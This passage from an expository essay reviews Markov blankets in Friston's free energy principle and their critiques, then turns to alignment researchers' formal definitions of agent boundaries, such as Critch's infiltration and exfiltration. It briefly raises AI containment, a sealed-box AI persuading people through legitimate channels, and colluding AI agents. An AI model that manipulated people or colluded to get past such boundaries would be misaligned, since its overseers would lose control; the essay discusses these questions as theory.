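Biehl and colleagues explain that newer versions also change what encodes the belief, from the actual internal state to the most likely one given the blanket. For the thermostat, this is the controller's most probable setting given the present thermometer reading and the heater's state. Biehl and colleagues' counterexamples to the lemma do not apply to these versions. But anyone who knows the reading and the heater's state can work out that setting without looking at the controller, so it is unclear why we should say that the controller holds the belief.

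Some versions add a condition that removes certain circulating motions connecting the four groups. Biehl and colleagues prove that, when this condition is combined with the missing links, sensory states can no longer directly influence internal states, and active states can no longer directly influence external ones. The thermometer could then affect the controller only through the heater, and the heater could warm the room only through the thermometer.

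Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied simple linear systems with weak links between the parts and found that the required conditions hold only for a very narrow range of parameters. To meet them, such a system needs a symmetry between perception and action that is unusual in living things. Similarly, the formula that Biehl and colleagues derived for their four-variable example shows that, with one coupling strength fixed, the internal and external variables are conditionally independent only at a few exact values of the other.

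Requiring an exact blanket may be too strict, however. In *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, Heins and Da Costa (2022) replied that blankets may become more likely as the number of variables grows. In *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, Sakthivadivel (2022) reached a similar conclusion for approximate blankets, which leave only a weak dependence between inside and outside. A cell has far more than four variables, so the results for small systems may be a poor guide to it.

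That makes it more plausible that organisms have approximate blankets, but it makes blankets less useful for telling organisms from everything else. If most large systems with few connections have them, so do many lifeless things. Friston had acknowledged in 2013 that blankets are everywhere and can be nested, with the blankets of cells inside those of organs, which are inside the animal's. He conjectured that living things have the blankets with the lowest entropy, meaning the ones that vary least. But he noted that a petrified stone also has low entropy, so low entropy could not be enough to identify a living thing.

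### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

The objections so far concern whether the right independences exist, but Bruineberg and colleagues argue that even an exact blanket would not by itself reveal an organism's boundary. They distinguish a Pearl blanket, a property of a statistical model, from a Friston blanket, which is supposed to be a real boundary between an organism and its environment. They compare the first to a contour line on a map and the second to a mountain. A Pearl blanket shows which variables we need to predict another, and we need further premises to conclude that it is also a physical boundary.

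In a preprint of the paper, Bruineberg and colleagues illustrate the gap with the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, which activates neurons in the spinal cord and makes the leg kick. The patient can also kick on purpose, and someone else can move the leg by kicking it. The network is:

Doctor's intention → Hammer → Spinal neurons

Patient's intention → Brain command → Spinal neurons

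Spinal neurons → Leg movement ← Outside kick

Suppose we choose Brain command as the internal state. Its blanket consists of its parent, Patient's intention; its child, Spinal neurons; and its co-parent, Hammer. Like Earthquake in the blanket of Burglary, Hammer is included because it is another possible explanation of a shared effect. Friston's rule classifies a blanket state with an external parent as sensory, so the doctor's hammer counts as one of the patient's sensory states.

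Choosing a larger interior does not help. If we count the patient's intention, brain command, spinal neurons and leg movement as internal, the blanket is Hammer and Outside kick, neither of which is part of the patient. This is statistically correct, since we need both to predict what the patient's body will do. It is a mistake only if we take the blanket to be the patient's surface.

Adding detail to the network can make the hammer external, but the boundary then depends on how much detail we include. The hammer stretches a tendon, and the tendon's signal activates the neurons. If we add Tendon between Hammer and Spinal neurons, Tendon replaces Hammer in the blanket of Brain command. We could add more steps between the tendon and the spinal cord, and each one would move the blanket further into the body. The modeller has to choose how many steps to include, because the definition of a Markov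 blanket does not determine the number.

We also have to choose the internal variables before we can find their blanket, as Friston did when he selected eight particles. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that if his supporters keep the Markov blanket as a statistical tool, it doesn't settle where an organism or a mind ends. To settle that, they would have to add premises about what an agent is and which model describes it correctly, and the boundary would then depend mostly on those premises.

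### Do agents need a single boundary?

The journal published 35 commentaries with the paper. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept the warning but consider the distinction too sharp. They think a researcher can start with a blanket as a mere tool and gradually add detail about the mechanisms, such as how a cell produces its own membrane. The model then makes increasingly specific claims about a real boundary. They regard these additions as part of the explanation, and think the blanket still helps to specify which parts of the model concern the boundary.

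They take a similar view of whether a system has a model of its environment. An outside observer can describe a Watt governor, a mechanical device that regulates an engine's speed, as being a model of its environment. Saying that a system has a model is a stronger claim, which they think is justified if it leads to new, testable predictions.

This is a good account of how scientific models improve, and it helps explain the gap between the two kinds of blanket. But it supports Bruineberg and colleagues on the main point. If adding membrane production makes a model of a cell more realistic, our evidence for the boundary comes from biology, and conditional independence alone would not have provided it.

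Another commentary argues that we should not expect a general theory of agents to provide a single boundary, and that relying on extra assumptions is neither arbitrary nor a reason to treat blankets as mere tools. This seems right about many real cases. Someone studying how a person loses heat might draw the boundary at the skin, while someone studying how that person remembers appointments might include a notebook. Both boundaries can reflect real facts. But philosophers had used Markov blankets to argue about whether the mind extends beyond the body, and on this defence the mathematics can't settle that question, because the researcher's purpose has to select the boundary first.

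### What the blanket leaves unexplained

Friston's four-way partition is a useful way to describe a system that senses and acts, if someone checks the conditional independences it assumes. His original argument that internal states encode correct beliefs fails, and short-range interactions do not guarantee an exact blanket. Newer versions of the argument may still show that some systems can be described as performing inference, but not that the system itself draws its boundary where a modeller finds a blanket.

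Recent work often uses the Markov blanket only to describe a living system's boundary. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026), for example, attributes the boundary itself to self-organisation and the organism's active maintenance of its internal conditions. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, likewise treat blankets as modelling tools that come after an account of how the organism is organised. They point out that pendulums, power grids and candles may all have a probabilistic steady state. Friston had excluded candle flames in 2013 because the gas flowing through them destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once.

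López-Díaz and Gershenson think the important question is whether a system regenerates the parts and constraints its own existence depends on. A cell makes and repairs its membrane, and dies if it stops. A thermostat has the same four kinds of state, but someone else has to build it and replace its parts when they wear out.

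## Can a Markov blanket define where an agent ends?

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, also want to define a boundary that a system maintains for itself. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch (2022) defines a living system as a part of the world with an interior and a boundary that approximately separates the interior from everything else. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward. The interior and boundary together make decisions that maintain this arrangement. His examples of boundaries include a cell membrane, a fence around a yard and a national border.

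Critch lists eight alignment problems that he thinks such a definition could help with. They include containment (keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through permitted channels), corrigibility (getting it to cooperate when its creators correct it), and penalising it for harmful side effects. He also hopes, though he calls this speculation, that respect for boundaries can serve as a general norm, because people with very different preferences could still agree on where information and influence flow.

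In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), an interviewer put a more ambitious hope to the alignment researcher davidad. Locating and protecting the important boundaries in the world, above all those of humans, would give us much, though not all, of what "safety" should mean in AI safety. The interviewer suggested using Markov blankets to locate them.

### Infiltration and exfiltration

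Critch treats the world as a Markov chain and splits its complete state at time t into an interior V, an active boundary A, a passive boundary P and an environment E. These correspond to Friston's internal, active, sensory and external states. Two conditional mutual informations measure how much the boundary leaks:

Infiltration = I( Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ )

Exfiltration = I( Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ ; Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ )

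Infiltration is the information that the present environment gives about the next interior and active boundary, beyond what the present interior and boundary already give. Exfiltration is the same quantity in the other direction. Critch combines the values for different times into one number, such as their average or maximum. If both measures are zero, the boundary is perfect. Critch expects real boundaries to leak a little, so he calls his concept an "approximate directed Markov blanket". It is directed because influence has separate channels in and out.

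Comparing one moment with the next avoids the problem that the thermostat with a memory poses for Friston's version. A controller that averages past readings causes no infiltration, because the formula conditions on the present interior, which includes the average.

However, the amount of infiltration depends on the length of a time step. Suppose the thermometer responds to the room after one second and the controller responds to the thermometer a second later. Infiltration is zero with one-second steps, but with one-minute steps the room affects the controller within a single step, so ordinary perception counts as infiltration. Critch leaves the choice of time step to later work and doesn't think it crucial.

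In a toy case, the environment is a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independent of the present interior and boundary. The interior's next bit copies the environment's bit with probability 0.1 and is otherwise set by a fair coin flip. The two bits then agree 55% of the time, and infiltration is about 0.007 bits. If the copying probability is 0.5, they agree 75% of the time and infiltration is about 0.19 bits. If the interior always copies the environment, infiltration is one bit.

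When the interior rarely copies the environment, infiltration is roughly proportional to the square of the probability of copying. If the interior copied the environment once in a thousand steps, infiltration would be less than a millionth of a bit. Infiltration can therefore be close to zero even when there are occasional crossings, which matters if a single crossing could do serious harm.

### Decisions and violations

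Critch uses these measures to say when we can describe a system as making decisions. A decision rule takes the present interior and boundary, but not the environment, and gives probabilities for the next interior and active boundary. The rule can match the system's behaviour perfectly only if the environment makes no further difference to that behaviour, which is the condition for zero infiltration.

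If there is any infiltration, every decision rule is at least slightly wrong. Critch suggests one measure of this error, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real probabilities and the rule's. By this measure, the best possible rule's error equals the infiltration. In the toy case with a copying probability of 0.1, the best rule for the interior is a fair coin, and its error is 0.007 bits per step.

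A system survives, in Critch's sense, as long as the same rule continues to describe it well. This requires the boundary to stay mostly intact and the system's choices not to destroy the boundary. The rule can describe a system well even if the system chooses badly, because the rule only has to predict what the system does.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), a plainer account of Critch's idea, defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. A virus that gets past someone's defences violates their boundary, but light entering their eyes does not. Critch is more permissive. He thinks two single-celled organisms that open their membranes to exchange DNA don't violate each other's boundaries if each does so by its own decision rule.

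Zero infiltration would not make a person safe, because a lie can still reach them through a proper channel, such as their ears. So can a persuasive message from an AI system in a sealed box. As one commenter on that post pointed out, knowing that attacks can come only through the expected channels helps little. To rule out manipulation, we would also need to say which inputs are acceptable.

Scott Garrabrant, who developed a related theory of agents called Cartesian frames, agreed with Critch that a boundary should screen off an agent's interior. But he doubted that the boundary divides neatly into active and passive parts, since both the agent and the environment may control some of its features, and neither may control others. Critch replied that one could assign each feature to whichever side controls it more.

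Critch also compared his definition with a 2022 textbook that Friston co-wrote on his own theory, and disagreed with it on three points. He thinks many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of minimising anything. He thinks assuming minimisation ignores how organisms can bargain with each other to save energy and use it for other goals. And he thinks organisms persist because they keep themselves working as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise. The point about bargaining is the weakest, because Friston's free energy measures surprise and inaccurate beliefs, not the energy organisms use.

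### Can a blanket follow a moving agent?

In November 2023 the alignment researcher Abram Demski published an argument by Sam Eisenstat that Markov blankets cannot mark the boundaries of agents, because agents move. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* uses the example of a grasshopper that may hop left or right depending on what it senses. In this example, each node of a Bayesian network describes one small region of space at one moment.

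We want a blanket whose inside contains the whole grasshopper and nothing else. If the inside includes only the region on the left, the grasshopper is outside it after hopping right. If the inside includes both regions, it always contains a patch of empty grass. We can't choose the blanket after seeing which way the grasshopper goes, because a Markov blanket is a property of the model before anyone knows the values of its variables. The problem doesn't arise for something that sits still or moves on a fixed course, but nearly everything we would call an agent responds to what it senses.

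One could instead build a network with a node for the grasshopper, wherever it is. But Demski argued that whoever built that network would already have found the agent, so they would not need a blanket to find it.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth replied that the argument works only against blankets that are sets of nodes in the physical graph. The general definition allows a blanket to be any random variable that makes the inside and outside independent, including one calculated from many physical variables. One example is the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and withdrew the argument.

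He also pointed out that the reply gives up the causal information that lets us tell the agent's inputs from its outputs. If the blanket consists of nodes in a causal graph, the arrows show what would happen if someone changed one of those nodes. "Skin temperature, wherever the skin is" is not a node in the physical graph, and changing it means changing different physical variables as the skin moves. Critch's definition needs a causal account of inputs and outputs to separate the passive boundary from the active one. Another participant suggested building a higher-level causal model whose interventions match those on the physical model. That could restore the causal account, but nobody in the exchange worked it out.

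The exchange shows that a Markov blanket can follow a moving agent. Critch's definition already allowed for this, since his four parts are functions of the world's state and don't have to occupy fixed regions of space. But it doesn't show how to find the right functions, and there are far more functions of the physical state than sets of nodes. Wentworth still thought agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but agreed that the simplest version doesn't explain where the agent is.

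### Detecting boundaries that change

*Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, argues that no model with a stable Markov blanket can capture what keeps organisms alive, because they continually destroy and regenerate their boundaries.

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) designed an algorithm to detect boundaries that move and change. It takes measurements of many small elements over time, such as the positions of particles, and labels each element as object, boundary or environment. The labels can change, but an element cannot go from environment to object without first belonging to the boundary.

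The model also has a few summary variables for each of the object, the boundary and the environment. Variables for the object and the environment can affect each other only through those for the boundary. The algorithm repeatedly estimates the summary variables from the current labels, updates the labels to fit them, and adjusts the model's parameters. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, which improves with fit and worsens with complexity.

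| System | Labels in the main result |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls | The moving balls are the object and the nearly still ones the environment. Balls join the boundary briefly when they collide. |
| A burning fuse | The flame is the object, its front and back edges are the boundary, and the burnt and unburnt fuse is the environment. |
| The Lorenz attractor, a point that moves chaotically between two regions | The point is the object in one region, the environment in the other and the boundary in between. |
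| A simulated cell made of particles | There are five objects: a disordered state, two stages of the membrane and two stages of the nucleus. |

The fuse is the most impressive result. Friston had excluded candle flames in 2013, and a fixed set of elements could not follow a flame along a fuse. The result for the cradle is also better than that of an older method with fixed labels, which always picked out the middle ball no matter how the balls moved.

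But the algorithm assumes a blanket instead of testing for one, because the model allows no direct link between object and environment. It can also give more than one answer for the same system. In another common result for the cradle, the still balls were the boundary, and the moving ball was the object on one side and the environment on the other. Some runs on the fuse labelled the burnt part as the object, though these scored worse. In the Lorenz attractor, the "object" and the "environment" are the same point at different times. The algorithm also gave the cell's membrane a new label when the membrane changed shape, but an account of agents should be able to follow one agent through such changes.

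Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that every element has a Markov blanket at every moment, so blankets cannot pick out objects by themselves. They use simplicity to choose among blankets, and say that good labels help us predict and compress data but have no special metaphysical significance. Their version of the algorithm assumes that the summary variables change linearly and do not affect how the labels change, which they say makes it unreliable for prediction.

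In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Gunnar Zarncke (2025) tried to find agents in unlabelled simulation data. His program groups variables that share information, then checks whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. The program quickly merged agents into one when they interacted or shared resources. It also counted separate solar panels that responded identically to sunlight as a single agent. Zarncke says the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data.

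### Rocks and cups

A rock also has a surface that separates its interior from its surroundings, and it usually lasts longer than an animal. Critch's formal conditions don't clearly exclude rocks. His definition is meant to exclude them by requiring decisions that keep the system going, but the decision rule "stay as you are" describes a rock very well and continues to do so over time.

Some alignment writers suggest that an agent must exchange a moderate amount of information with its environment, more than a rock but less than pure noise. That would exclude the rock, but probably not the thermostat. Another reply is that a rock's boundary is less robust than it looks. A hammer can destroy a rock, but a person hit with the same hammer may survive, because people act to keep themselves within livable limits.

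*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) accepts that a cup has a Markov blanket, made up of its wall, rim and handle, but says this blanket is a different kind of boundary from the user's. Both blankets meet the same mathematical definition, so any difference between them must come from something other than the definition.

A test on simulated chemistry suggests that Markov blankets are too common to distinguish organisms from their surroundings. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) examined spots of chemical that grow and divide somewhat like cells. The flow of chemicals across a spot's edge accounted for about 38% of the linear dependence between inside and outside, but in a nonlinear check, conditioning on this flow increased the dependence. The concentration at the edge accounted for only about a fifth of the nonlinear dependence. Conditioning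 on a thick band around the spot made the two sides independent, but diffusion produces such bands everywhere, so a thick blanket does not distinguish a spot from any other region.

### Do we need interventions?

The reply about the hammer concerns what would happen if someone struck the rock, even if nobody ever does. But infiltration and exfiltration depend only on the histories that the model makes likely. Suppose that in the toy case the interior copies the environment's bit half the time. Infiltration is 0.19 bits if the environment's bit is 1 half the time, but about 0.008 bits if it is 1 only 1% of the time, although the mechanism is the same. If the bit is always 0, infiltration is zero, even if the interior would copy any change.

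The same problem affects attempts to find boundaries in simulated worlds. Lenia is an artificial-life simulation in which some patterns, called gliders, hold together as they move. If we consider only histories of a single glider in empty space, many ways of dividing the world will show little infiltration. To tell which divisions are real boundaries, we need histories in which the glider meets obstacles or other patterns, and we have to decide how likely those histories are.

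Even if the real world has a correct distribution over histories, we still have to choose one to use, because nobody knows the correct one in full. The correct distribution might also give little weight to the rare situations that matter most for safety.

Intervening is a more direct way to find out. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed a causal definition of agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. This definition excludes the rock. In the toy case, changing the environment's bit would reveal the copying. But someone still has to choose which variables to describe and intervene on, and intervening on people may be impossible or unethical.

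### Agents inside their environments

Standard theories of ideal agents assume a fixed boundary between agent and environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, exchanges only actions and observations with its environment. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's policy, although a real AI system is part of the physical world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that an environment containing another AIXI is not among those AIXI considers, so the usual guarantees do not apply.

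*The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) places the agent inside a simulated world that can run any computer program. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells that follow the same simple rule. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its eight neighbours, which form its boundary. To predict the cell two steps ahead, we need the 24 cells around it, so the boundary grows with the length of the prediction. An agent is a program running on some of the cells. The paper proves that if the agent's inputs are exactly the boundary of its internal state over some number of steps, we can describe it in the usual way, as an agent that partly observes its environment. But this definition starts with the agent's cells already chosen, so it provides no way to find an agent or follow one that moves.

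*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) comes closer to choosing the boundary. In Fagan's model, agent and environment affect each other only through "ports", which he identifies as a Markov blanket. The condition on the agent's side is essentially that infiltration is zero. Among the possible boundaries, he picks the smallest one for which the system gets the most goal-directed work out of the information it processes and preserves. The boundary can therefore change if we attribute a different goal to the system.

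*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) describes the smallest model that can predict an agent and its environment together. This model groups histories that give the same probabilities for all future actions and observations. Someone must already have separated the actions from the observations, so this approach too leaves the boundary to the modeller.

Other proposals don't assume a single fixed boundary. López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest looking for many overlapping blankets, one for each process that helps maintain an organism. *From Passive Mirrors to Active Agents* (2026) proposes that robots on a network use conditional mutual information to update their blankets as they move. When two robots approach the same corridor, each robot's state would enter the other's blanket, and the two would start to coordinate.

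### Has anyone tried this on a trained AI system?

No published study appears to have measured infiltration or exfiltration for a trained AI system. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) uses a related method, which looks for groups of cooperating AI agents by measuring mutual information between their internal representations. The method does not condition on a boundary, so it cannot show whether information has bypassed one. The paper warns that a high value may reflect direct interaction, shared inputs or shared labels. For example, two agents that read the same instructions could score highly without communicating.

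Engineers already know the intended boundary of a language model that only reads and writes text. The boundary is harder to identify for an AI agent that stores notes in files, runs other programs and works alongside copies of itself. Zarncke points out that such a system may be spread over several computers and depend on human operators, and that an overlooked common cause could lead us to misplace its boundary.

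Copies of an agent raise the same difficulty as the solar panels, since a method based on shared information may treat them as one agent. This is not obviously a mistake. Critch notes that all the copies would also share one boundary under functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everything that runs the same function. But he adds that this only moves the problem from physical space to the space of algorithms, where we would still have to decide which computations count as the same.
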